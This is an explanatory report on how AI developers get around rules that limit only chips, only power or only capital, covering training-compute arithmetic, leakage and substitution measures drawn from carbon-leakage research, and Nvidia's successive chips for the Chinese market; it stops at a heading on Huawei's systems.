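# How AI developers get around rules that limit only chips, only power or only capital

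## What goes into a large training run, and what it means to limit one input

To train a model, an AI developer runs a program that works through a very large body of text, images or other data. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. For the largest models, this training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The chips need electricity, and the chips, buildings and grid connections cost money. Governments have begun to limit each of these inputs, usually one at a time and for unrelated reasons. A single-input rule limits only one of them. Developers can respond by using more of an input that nobody has limited, or by getting the limited one somewhere else.

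The size of a training run matters because models trained on more compute perform better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, starts from this finding in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For current language models, a common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters, times the number of training examples, times the number of passes through the data. Doubling both the size of the model and the amount of data therefore takes four times the operations. Better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations, but for any given method, more compute generally produces a better model.

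### The arithmetic of a run

Counting from the hardware side gives an identity, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues present as one of two ways to estimate a model's training compute:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time**

Peak speed is the number of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Real runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the speed of large runs at around 30 to 50% of peak.

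Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, uses 40% of that speed, and trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

For comparison, Epoch AI applies the same method to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 operations, less than one forty-thousandth as many as in the worked example. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The worked example is therefore a large run by the standards of early 2025, but no longer an exceptional one.

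Because the four terms multiply, an increase in one can offset a shortfall in another. A developer who loses half its chips can reach the same total by training for twice as long. One who raises the share of speed used from 30% to 50% can reach the same total with 40% fewer chips. The identity does not show that a longer run delays the finished model, or that developers can't raise utilisation indefinitely. A developer with no chips at all cannot compensate, because the product is zero whatever the other terms are.

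### Two units for counting chips

Chips differ in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Researchers often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. The H100 is the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

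The conversion uses speed at 8-bit precision, meaning arithmetic on numbers eight binary digits long. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the H100's peak speed at this precision as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second. Its peak at 16 bits is about half that, close to the 10^15 in the worked example, so the example's 100,000 chips are roughly 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024 and 690,000 by March 2026. H100e measures rated speed, so two stocks of chips with the same H100e can perform differently in practice.

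US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP). Its legal definition is in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put a data-centre chip in the most tightly controlled category. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

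H100e measures a quantity of computing, while TPP rates a single chip, so a TPP threshold on each chip doesn't limit the total. On paper, a little over three chips with a TPP just under 4,800 match one H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closes part of this gap by also testing performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This brings many slower chips under control. BIS still uses TPP in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and meets a limit on memory bandwidth, among other conditions.

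### Where electricity and capital enter

Electricity and money together determine how many chips a developer can own and run, though neither appears in the training identity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses, which comes to nearly 1.4 kilowatts per chip. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about 138 megawatts (MW). Running at full draw for 100 days, they would use about 330 gigawatt-hours, which would cost around $28 million at the US industrial price that Epoch AI uses, 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

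The capital cost is far larger. Epoch AI's model puts it at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which is the power drawn by a data centre's computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for the other $12 billion. At that rate, the 100,000 chips and their data centre would cost about $5 billion. Comparing this with one run's $28 million power bill somewhat overstates the difference, because the equipment is used for many runs over several years. Spread over its working life, a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, and the model's inputs imply that electricity makes up roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%. The annual total rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

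The price of electricity therefore seems to be a weak restraint on a developer who can afford the chips. But a project can be stopped if its site can't get enough power by a given date, and a rule that limits power works mainly by restricting that supply.

A data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, shows all three inputs at current scale. Amazon owns the chips and the AI company Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that in October 2026 the site had 818,000 H100e of computing and 1,037 MW of IT power, at a capital cost of $39.3 billion. One gigawatt can power around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). If the whole site worked on the 100-day run above at the same utilisation, the run would take about 12 days, but an operator may divide a site among many jobs and users.

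Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its figure for IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Epoch AI calculates the dollar figure from IT power at a fixed rate, so it is not independent evidence.

The proportions between inputs also vary from site to site. The largest data centre that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 MW of IT power and 1.475 million H100e. That is about 1,180 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 790 at New Carlisle. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia chips, while New Carlisle uses Amazon's own, which on paper need about 50% more power for the same computing. A developer limited to even less efficient chips would need still more power.

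### Three kinds of rule and their aims

Governments have regulated chips more heavily than any other input because of AI. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) says computing is an appealing target for regulation because large training runs need conspicuous physical infrastructure, governments can deny access to advanced chips, and computing operations can be counted. The leading example of chip regulation is the US export controls on advanced AI chips bound for China, which began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

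Governments usually limit power through permits for the buildings that would use it. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a pause of up to a year on new large data centres. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* describes the pause as a halt to state environmental reviews of incomplete applications for sites of 50 MW or more. The main example of a limit on capital is the US Treasury's outbound investment programme, which since January 2025 has prohibited some American investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies and required investors to report others.

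The officials behind these rules want different things. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites national security, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original controls as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Hochul spoke of utility bills and natural resources in a statement quoted in ABC7 New York's *Gov. Hochul signs executive order pausing new AI data centers* (2026). *New York, a state without nearly any data centers* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that the state will use the pause to write rules that protect the environment and the grid. Slowing AI down is not among those reasons. The Treasury programme also rests on national security, but it controls capital, keeping American money, and the contacts and management help that come with it, away from Chinese firms working on sensitive technology.

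What counts as a leak depends on which of these aims the pause is meant to serve. Suppose a company drops a planned site in New York and builds it in Ohio. For the governor, the pause has worked, because New York's grid and residents have been spared the burden. Someone who hoped the pause would reduce the world's AI computing would see a complete leak. If the company instead stays in New York and generates power by burning gas on its own land, the pause achieves the state's aim of relieving the grid but fails to protect the neighbours from the exhaust.

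The same is true of the national-security rules. When a Chinese company rents American chips in a third country, no restricted chip has entered China, yet the company can train the model that BIS was worried about. And if a Gulf or Chinese state fund replaces an American investor in a Chinese firm, the Treasury has kept American money out, but the firm may be no worse off.

### Substitution and leakage

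Substitution is one of two ways developers get around these limits, and the two call for different remedies. It means using more of an unregulated input, or a poorer version of the regulated one, to reach the same result. A developer who lacks the best chips can train for 200 days instead of 100, or connect three slow chips in place of a fast one and pay for the extra power. A developer who substitutes in this way can comply fully with the rule.

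Leakage means that the regulated activity continues outside the rule's reach, in another country or through an illegal or unregulated channel. Examples include smuggled H100s and H100s that a restricted company rents abroad. The terms of the training identity need not change, because the developer has the same chips at the same speed and only their location or legal status is different.

Stricter enforcement, or agreement with more countries, can reduce leakage. Neither does much about substitution, which breaks no rule. To reduce substitution, a government has to move the threshold or regulate another input as well. According to Ansari, the chip controls rest on the assumption that officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and keep restricted companies from renting equivalent computing or combining weaker chips. All but the last concern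 leakage. Ansari judges that the controls themselves provide none of these capabilities.

Some responses fall between the two categories. On-site gas turbines replace grid power with capital and fuel, which looks like substitution, but if the rule was meant to limit a data centre's total power use, they are also an unregulated source of the regulated input. The classification again depends on the rule's aim. Comparing rules with different aims requires a common measure, and computing is the obvious candidate. The comparison can then use the leakage rate, which is the share developers regain of the computing a rule would have removed, and the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input replaces another.

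The evidence on these questions is very uneven. Chip rules have by far the most, drawn from four years of controls, customs data and sales disclosures. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collects estimates of chip imports by country, of output at the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and of smuggling into China. Even this evidence is highly uncertain, and the smuggling estimate through 2025 ranges from the equivalent of 290,000 H100 chips to 1.6 million.

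New York's pause is less than five months old, so evidence on power limits has to come largely from how developers respond to ordinary shortages of grid capacity. Evidence on capital rules is the scarcest, because an investment that an American fund decided against leaves no record comparable to customs data on chip shipments or satellite photographs of data centres. How much computing the money would have bought is even harder to estimate.

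## How to measure leakage and substitution

A smuggled chip and a gas turbine beside a data centre each give a developer computing that a rule would otherwise have denied it. Four measures help compare such different paths. The leakage rate is how much of the lost computing a path restores, and the cost premium is how much extra that computing costs. The lag is how long the path takes to open, and the path capacity is how much computing it can deliver.

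### Four measures

The leakage rate comes from research on climate policy, where economists study whether a carbon price in one country cuts emissions or merely moves them. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. If a country cuts 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 25, the rate is 25%. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives a hypothetical example of complete leakage, in which a carbon price on Dutch power stations cuts Dutch emissions by one tonne, but the country imports more electricity and emissions elsewhere in the European carbon market rise by one tonne.

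For computing, a path's leakage rate is the amount developers regain through that path, divided by the amount the rule would have removed if nobody had adapted. The amount regained includes both computing moved abroad and computing regained at home by substitution. The carbon measure instead divides by the fall in emissions that actually occurs at home.

Suppose a rule would cut the compute available to a country's developers by 100,000 H100e if they did not adapt. They rent 40,000 abroad and replace another 20,000 at home with weaker chips. Renting then has a leakage rate of 40% and weaker chips 20%, and the rule's net effect is a cut of 40,000. The carbon formula would divide the 40,000 rented abroad by the 80,000 fall in domestic compute and give 50%. Both figures are correct, but rates with a common denominator can be added across paths.

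A path's cost premium is what a unit of computing costs through that path, divided by what it cost before the rule. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips and a $5 billion data centre, one H100e cost about $50,000 to build. A path that delivers the same computing for $75,000 has a cost premium of 1.5. The calculation should include everything the path adds, such as extra electricity, middlemen's fees and the time engineers spend adapting software.

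The lag is the time from a rule taking effect to a path delivering computing at scale. Because of lags, a leakage rate means little unless the period is stated. If a rule removes the same amount of computing each year, and a path restores none of it for two years and all of it after that, the leakage rate is 100% in the third year but 50% over the first four years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) quotes earlier work, according to which developers turn to smuggling, chips outside the controls, and cloud computing in the short term, and have an incentive in the medium term to find ways of using larger quantities of lower-grade chips. This order seems plausible, but it doesn't come with dates.

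Path capacity is the most computing that a path around a rule can deliver before something else runs out. For using weaker chips, the limit might be factory output or electricity, and for renting abroad, it might be the number of suitable chips that foreign cloud companies own. Capacity can grow as companies build more or shrink as governments close routes.

### What research on carbon leakage found

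Economists estimate carbon leakage either with models, usually before a policy starts, or from data collected afterwards. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of both kinds. In these systems, a government caps emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Across 25 modelling studies, leakage rates ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions outside the regulated area fell too, for example because cleaner technology spread. Rates can also exceed 100%, which means the policy raises global emissions. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) cites one model whose results ranged from 25% to 130%, depending on assumptions about market structure and how readily buyers switch between countries' products.

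Some of this variation has identifiable causes. Chen and colleagues found that when a policy covered an additional 10 percentage points of global emissions, the modelled leakage rate was about 4.7 points lower. Measures against leakage, such as a carbon charge on imports, lowered the rate by about 9 points. Leakage also depends on which countries take part. In one model they review, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort.

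After-the-fact studies have mostly found much less leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?*, examined the carbon embodied in traded goods and found no evidence that the EU's emissions trading system had caused leakage. Dechezlepretre, Muûls and Stoerk (2021) looked for shifts within multinational companies, which should find it easiest to move production because they already have sites in several regions. They tracked 1,122 companies from 2007 to 2014, 261 of them subject to the EU system, and found no evidence that it had shifted emissions from Europe to the rest of the world.

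Investment is the exception. Chen and colleagues pooled four after-the-fact studies of where companies invest and found a clear shift away from regulated areas. These studies mostly count subsidiaries and investments rather than tonnes of carbon, so the result isn't a leakage rate. The shift can come quickly, as in China's pilot carbon trading systems, where it was visible within about three years at an average carbon price of only around $5 a tonne.

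Modeled and observed leakage differ for several reasons, which don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. Most of the trade studies cover the early years of the EU system, when vulnerable industries received generous free permits, so they tested a fairly weak rule. Studies of individual companies or plants also miss economy-wide effects, such as when a carbon price reduces demand for fuel, which lowers its world price and encourages other countries to burn more. Models can include that effect, but many assume that capital can't move between countries, so they leave out the investment response that researchers have observed.

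Because past carbon prices have been weak, Misch and Wingender, both at the International Monetary Fund, studied energy prices, which have varied far more. Using data on 38 countries and 21 sectors, they estimated that a 1% rise in a sector's energy price cut its domestic emissions by about 0.52% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 0.32%. They combined these figures with each country's trade to get an average leakage rate of 25%, close to the mean of the models. This suggests that the models do not simply exaggerate leakage.

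Rates vary widely around the average, however. Misch and Wingender put the rate at 7% for the United States, 14% for China and 44% for Luxembourg, because small open economies export more of their carbon relative to what they emit. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* shows similar variation across 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. The median rate is about 3%, but the mean is 14% because a minority of sectors and countries have high rates. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimates that leakage through trade offset around 13% of domestic emission cuts in cement and steel.

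None of these percentages can be used as a leakage rate for AI computing. The investment results are probably the most relevant, because AI computing is growing so fast that a rule mainly affects data centres not yet built. Chen and colleagues report that investment leakage is stronger in industries that can move easily or need less capital. Data centres are fairly mobile but need a great deal of capital, so even this comparison is uncertain.

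Electricity may be another useful parallel. A power company in a regulated US state can import electricity from a neighbouring state, and models and after-the-fact studies agree relatively well that this leakage occurs. In one model of California's system, leakage was 45%. Computing also travels over a network, and over longer distances than electricity, so a developer can use a data centre abroad without moving its staff or customers.

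### The elasticity of substitution

A leakage rate describes what happened under a particular rule, while the elasticity of substitution (σ) describes how easily one input can replace another. It measures how much a producer changes the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the price of chips relative to power leads a cost-minimising developer to use about 2% fewer chips per unit of power, and if it is zero, the mix doesn't change.

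Economists often assume that this number is the same at every scale, which gives the constant-elasticity formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for computing and researchers, and get an elasticity of 2.58 from one version of their model and about zero from another. With two inputs, A and B, that have equal weight, the formula is

**output = (½ × A^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

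Here A, B and output all start at 1, so 0.5 means half the original amount. The formula is undefined at σ = 0 and σ = 1, but output approaches the smaller of A and B as σ approaches 0, and √(AB) as σ approaches 1.

Suppose a rule halves A and the developer responds by doubling B. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1. The two terms in the bracket are then ½ × 2 and ½ × 0.5, which add to 1.25, so output is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The table gives the result for other elasticities and the amount of B that would bring output back to 1.

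| Elasticity | Output with half of A and twice the B | B needed to restore output with half of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 1.0 | 2 times the original |
| 2 | About 1.13 | About 1.67 times the original |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a limit on one input caps output however much the developer spends on the other. At 0.5, for example, a rule that cut A to a quarter of its original level would keep output below half its original level, no matter how much B the developer added. If the elasticity is above 1, the developer can do without the limited input altogether. At 2, for example, four times the original amount of B would replace A.

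The number of chips and the length of a training run behave as if their elasticity of substitution were 1, because training compute is proportional to their product. But the assumption of a constant elasticity is doubtful at the extremes. A developer might double the length of a run, but a run a hundred times as long would be useless.

### Chips and power

For a given type of chip, power and chips are close to perfect complements, because each chip needs its own supply of power. A site that gets half the power it planned for can run about half its chips at full speed, and a developer with spare power but no chips gains nothing from it. The elasticity of substitution between them is slightly above zero only because operators can run chips below full power at some loss of speed.

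A developer can substitute power for chip efficiency by doing the same work on less efficient chips that draw more power. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a large system built from Chinese-designed chips, performs about 300 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, against 180 × 10^15 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, also from Tom's Hardware, reports that the Huawei system draws 559 kilowatts, against 145 for Nvidia's. It therefore uses about 2.3 times as much power per operation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the ratio at 2.6. At the lower ratio, matching one Nvidia system would take about 335 kilowatts of Huawei equipment.

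Economists have seen the same pattern in ordinary industry. Atkeson and Kehoe, in *Models of energy use*, start from the fact that energy use responds little to prices over time, yet differs considerably between countries with different prices. One explanation is the "putty-clay" model. A company can choose among many designs before it buys a machine (the putty), but the energy the machine needs is fixed once it is installed (the clay). Capital and energy are therefore complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run. Struckmeyer (1987), in *The Putty-Clay Perspective on the Capital-Energy Complementarity Debate*, also found long-run substitution, although further tests suggested that neither this model nor the standard alternative described production adequately.

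Long-run substitution may happen fairly quickly in AI, because developers replace chips after a few years and constantly add new ones. Their mix of chips can change much faster than the machinery in a steel mill. A developer short of power can also substitute in the other direction, by buying more efficient chips to get more computing from each megawatt.

### Taking the cheapest path first

A developer facing a rule usually has several paths available at different costs. In the simplest model, it uses the cheapest path until it reaches capacity, then moves to the next cheapest, and stops when more computing is no longer worth the price. Electricity markets work in much the same way, with the cheapest power stations running first.

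In an invented example, a rule would remove 100,000 H100e, and a developer has two ways to replace them. Renting abroad can supply 30,000 H100e at a cost premium of 1.2, meaning 1.2 times the old cost, and weaker chips can supply 50,000 at a premium of 2. A developer willing to pay double will use both options in full and regain 80,000 H100e, for a combined leakage rate of 80% at an average premium of 1.7. A developer willing to pay only 1.5 times the old cost will just rent the 30,000 H100e abroad, for a leakage rate of 30%.

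A budget can have a similar effect. If the developer can spend no more than the 100,000 H100e would originally have cost, it can rent as much as the rental path allows and then afford only 32,000 H100e of weaker chips, for a total of 62,000 H100e. A path's cost premium therefore reduces computing most when the developer is short of capital.

The amount by which a rule raises costs is a poor measure of how much computing it removes. Suppose a rich developer wants 100,000 H100e and has only one path around the rule. If that path has a premium of 2.5 but room for 95,000 H100e, the developer will pay two and a half times the old price and lose just 5% of the computing. If it has a premium of 1.1 but room for only 10,000 H100e, the developer will pay 10% more for the computing that gets through and lose the other 90%. High prices for smuggled chips are therefore weak evidence that export controls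 are reducing total computing.

The model leaves out competition between developers, delays in opening paths, and inputs that paths share. When several developers compete for a path that is nearly full, sellers can charge far more than their own costs, and the premium rises towards the most that any buyer will pay. A developer in a hurry may start with an expensive path that is already open and switch to a cheaper one later. Paths can also draw on the same inputs, so their capacities can't always be added together. For example, weaker chips need more electricity for the same computation, so a limit on power would also reduce how much developers could use them to get around the chip rules.

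### The counterfactual problem

The hardest part of estimating a leakage rate is the denominator, the compute the rule would have removed without leakage. Researchers can search customs data, company accounts or satellite images for chips that developers obtained, but nobody observes how many they would have bought without the rule. Suppose developers obtained 300,000 H100e through some path. The leakage rate is 60% if the rule would otherwise have removed 500,000, but 20% if it would have removed 1.5 million.

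The numerator is often uncertain too. The highest smuggling estimate for China through 2025 is about 5.5 times the lowest. If the denominator is also uncertain by a factor of three, the highest possible leakage rate would be more than 16 times the lowest.

Past purchases are a poor guide to what a country would have bought without a rule if its purchases were growing fast. After three years, they would be 8 times as large if they doubled every year and 27 times as large if they tripled. Buyers may also stockpile chips when they expect a rule, which inflates purchases just before it and makes the later fall look bigger. Climate economists worry about a similar effect, in which fuel producers who expect a carbon policy extract more today.

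Fowlie and Reguant, in *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk*, define leakage as the change in foreign emissions that a regulation causes, excluding changes that would have happened anyway. Estimating that change is difficult even with good data. In earlier work with a third economist, they tried nearly 200 plausible versions of their statistical model for each outcome. The versions gave effects in the same direction but of very different sizes. For synthetic rubber, the middle half of the estimates implied that a 1% rise in US production costs would cut exports by 8% to 17%. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* adds that production and investment can shift for reasons unrelated to policy, such as growing demand in other regions.

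A comparison group can help when the rule doesn't affect that group. Studies of the EU carbon market could compare regulated companies with unregulated ones. Comparing AI developers who face chip restrictions with their unrestricted rivals is less reliable, because while chips are scarce, those that a Chinese company can't buy will probably go to someone else. The rivals then grow faster because of the rule, and the comparison overstates the restricted developers' loss. Because the chips would still be used elsewhere, a rule could also cut China's computing substantially while barely reducing the world's total.

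Misch and Wingender point out that if a policy barely changes domestic emissions, the denominator of the leakage rate is close to zero, so the estimate could be almost anything. Likewise, a power limit in a place where nobody planned to build has no meaningful leakage rate, even if a few companies later cite it as their reason for building elsewhere.

The other three measures depend less on the counterfactual. Researchers can often find out what a chip costs through a path, when the first large deliveries arrived and how many chips a factory can make, without knowing what developers would otherwise have bought. Path capacity also limits how much computing a path can restore. If foreign cloud companies have only 50,000 H100e to rent out, renting can't replace more than that, whatever the true size of the loss.

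## Using weaker chips and more electricity

The US chip controls limit the performance of individual chips, so buyers in China can comply by using more chips of a lower grade and paying for the extra electricity. Most of those chips have come from Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia, the American market leader, redesigned its products to fall just under each new limit. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, designs a rival line called Ascend and makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them.

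### Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market

Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has repeatedly changed the measures it uses to decide which chips need a licence. Until 2026, Nvidia had a new product within months of each change.

| Rule | What BIS measured | Chip that answered it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic speed combined with the speed of links between chips | A800, then H800 | About 1 month, then 5 |
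| October 2023 | Arithmetic speed, and arithmetic speed per unit of chip area | H20 | About 6 months to volume deliveries |
| April 2025 | Memory speed and link speed, at the H20's level | RTX Pro 6000D | About 3 months |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic speed and memory speed, for chips already on sale in the US | No new chip; Nvidia sold the H200 under licence | About 7 months to the first sizeable deliveries |

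The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters in training because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, so the company slowed the chip's links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept its arithmetic speed the same and announced the modified version as the A800 in November 2022. Officials had warned Nvidia by letter in late August, which gave it about six weeks' head start. The H800 followed in March 2023 and was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second.

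An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the only term in the training identity that falls is the share of that speed used. Engineers can recover part of the loss, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on H800s. The rule therefore probably reduced Chinese buyers' computing only slightly for about a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced these criteria in a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density. The density test covers chips that are slow only because they are small. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours strict chip controls, reports in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) that a chip with a performance density above 5.92 needs a licence even if its TPP is as low as 1,600.

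Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,370, or 15% of an H100's. The company disabled much of the arithmetic capacity on a full-sized chip, which lowered its density as well as its speed. Matching the 100,000-chip cluster from the first worked example would take about 667,000 H20s. IFP cites figures showing that a server with eight H20s draws 4.2 kilowatts, while one with eight H200s draws 10.2 kilowatts. The H200 is a later chip with the H100's arithmetic speed and faster memory. At those rates, the H20 cluster would draw about 350 MW, compared with 128 MW for a cluster of 100,000 H200s.

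The H20 cluster would also cost more to buy. IFP's prices for spring 2025 are about $150,000 for an H20 server and $400,000 to $500,000 for an H200 server. At those prices, the H20 cluster's servers would cost $12.5 billion and the H200 cluster's would cost $5 billion to $6.3 billion. For training, the H20 hardware alone would therefore cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

IFP judges, however, that the H20 outperformed the banned H100 at serving, which means running a finished model for users. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia had left the H20's memory almost intact. The chip reads 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.3 for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200. Per dollar of server, it offered two to three times the memory speed of an H200.

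*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Most were presumably H20s, because the H800 had needed a licence since November 2023. A million H20s have the arithmetic speed of about 150,000 H100s but the memory speed of about 1.2 million. The 2023 rule therefore seems to have worked fairly well if the chips are counted in H100e, but it would hardly have hindered a company serving a chatbot to millions of people, which depends more on memory speed. Memory speed also matters for training, because developers now train models partly by having them write many trial answers, which is the same kind of work as serving.

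BIS closed this gap in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and any chip with comparable memory or link speed would need a licence. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. Some Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips while their orders were frozen. In July, Nvidia announced that the US government would grant the licences. By then Nvidia also had the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip with slower memory that needed no licence.

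Chinese regulators then stopped companies from buying either chip, even though American rules allowed the sales, apparently to help domestic suppliers. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter it reported in November 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. At $10,000 to $13,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 to 5,000 chips.

### The B30A and the H200

In the autumn of 2025 Washington was considering a more powerful export model, the B30A. It was to be half of a B300, then the best chip in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with one piece of processor silicon instead of two and four stacks of memory instead of eight. IFP estimated what a Chinese developer would pay to match a B300 training cluster with twice as many B30As. Networking would cost 2 times as much, servers 1.1 times and energy 0.8 times. These items make up 19%, 71% and 10% of a typical cluster's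 cost, so

0.19 × 2 + 0.71 × 1.1 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24.

The energy figure looks optimistic. IFP inferred it from the H20, which draws less power than an H200 partly because Nvidia disabled so much of it. Even if both clusters used the same amount of energy, though, the premium would be only 1.26. Splitting a fast chip into two cheaper halves is evidently a much milder restriction than the one that produced the H20. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing as China in 2026 if Washington banned all exports of American AI chips to China and nobody smuggled any, but less than 4 times as much if it approved the B30A.

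President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, an older chip than the B30A, and BIS issued the rule in January. The rule's TPP ceiling of 21,000 excludes the B30A, which was expected to have a TPP of 30,000. The rule also covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia could no longer respond by building a new chip to fit the limit. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that this requirement rules out chips designed solely for export.

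The Bureau of Industry and Security attached other conditions. A seller may export to China no more than half as much of a product as it has shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The government also collected a 25% tariff by having the chips pass through the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

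IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the volume limit would allow up to a million chips. By January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, at around $27,000 each. But deliveries lagged well behind the rule change, largely because Beijing was restricting imports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that a senior Commerce Department official told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal".

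The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which can't supply enough power for them. This is a rare case of electricity limiting a Chinese buyer.

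Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026 and then stopped. The company announced this a day after the US government tightened its export rules again. At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s (roughly 89,000 H100e), less than a tenth of IFP's ceiling. The sales made up 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

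Even these sales may have left American buyers with less computing. The H200 needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same type. If suppliers can't make more of this memory, every 100,000 H200s use up enough for 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, IFP estimates that 1.7 units of computing are lost for each unit exported. On that basis, 89,000 H200s would have displaced about 67,000 B200s, or some 150,000 H100e.

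This figure is an upper limit because it applies only to new production, of which Nvidia made about 250,000 between January and early March. Nvidia also had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and IFP itself finds only weak evidence that selling existing stock deprives anyone in the United States. The figure also implies that, while memory is scarce, making older chips for China lowers the world's total AI computing, which is an odd result for anyone who wants that total to fall.

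### Huawei's larger systems

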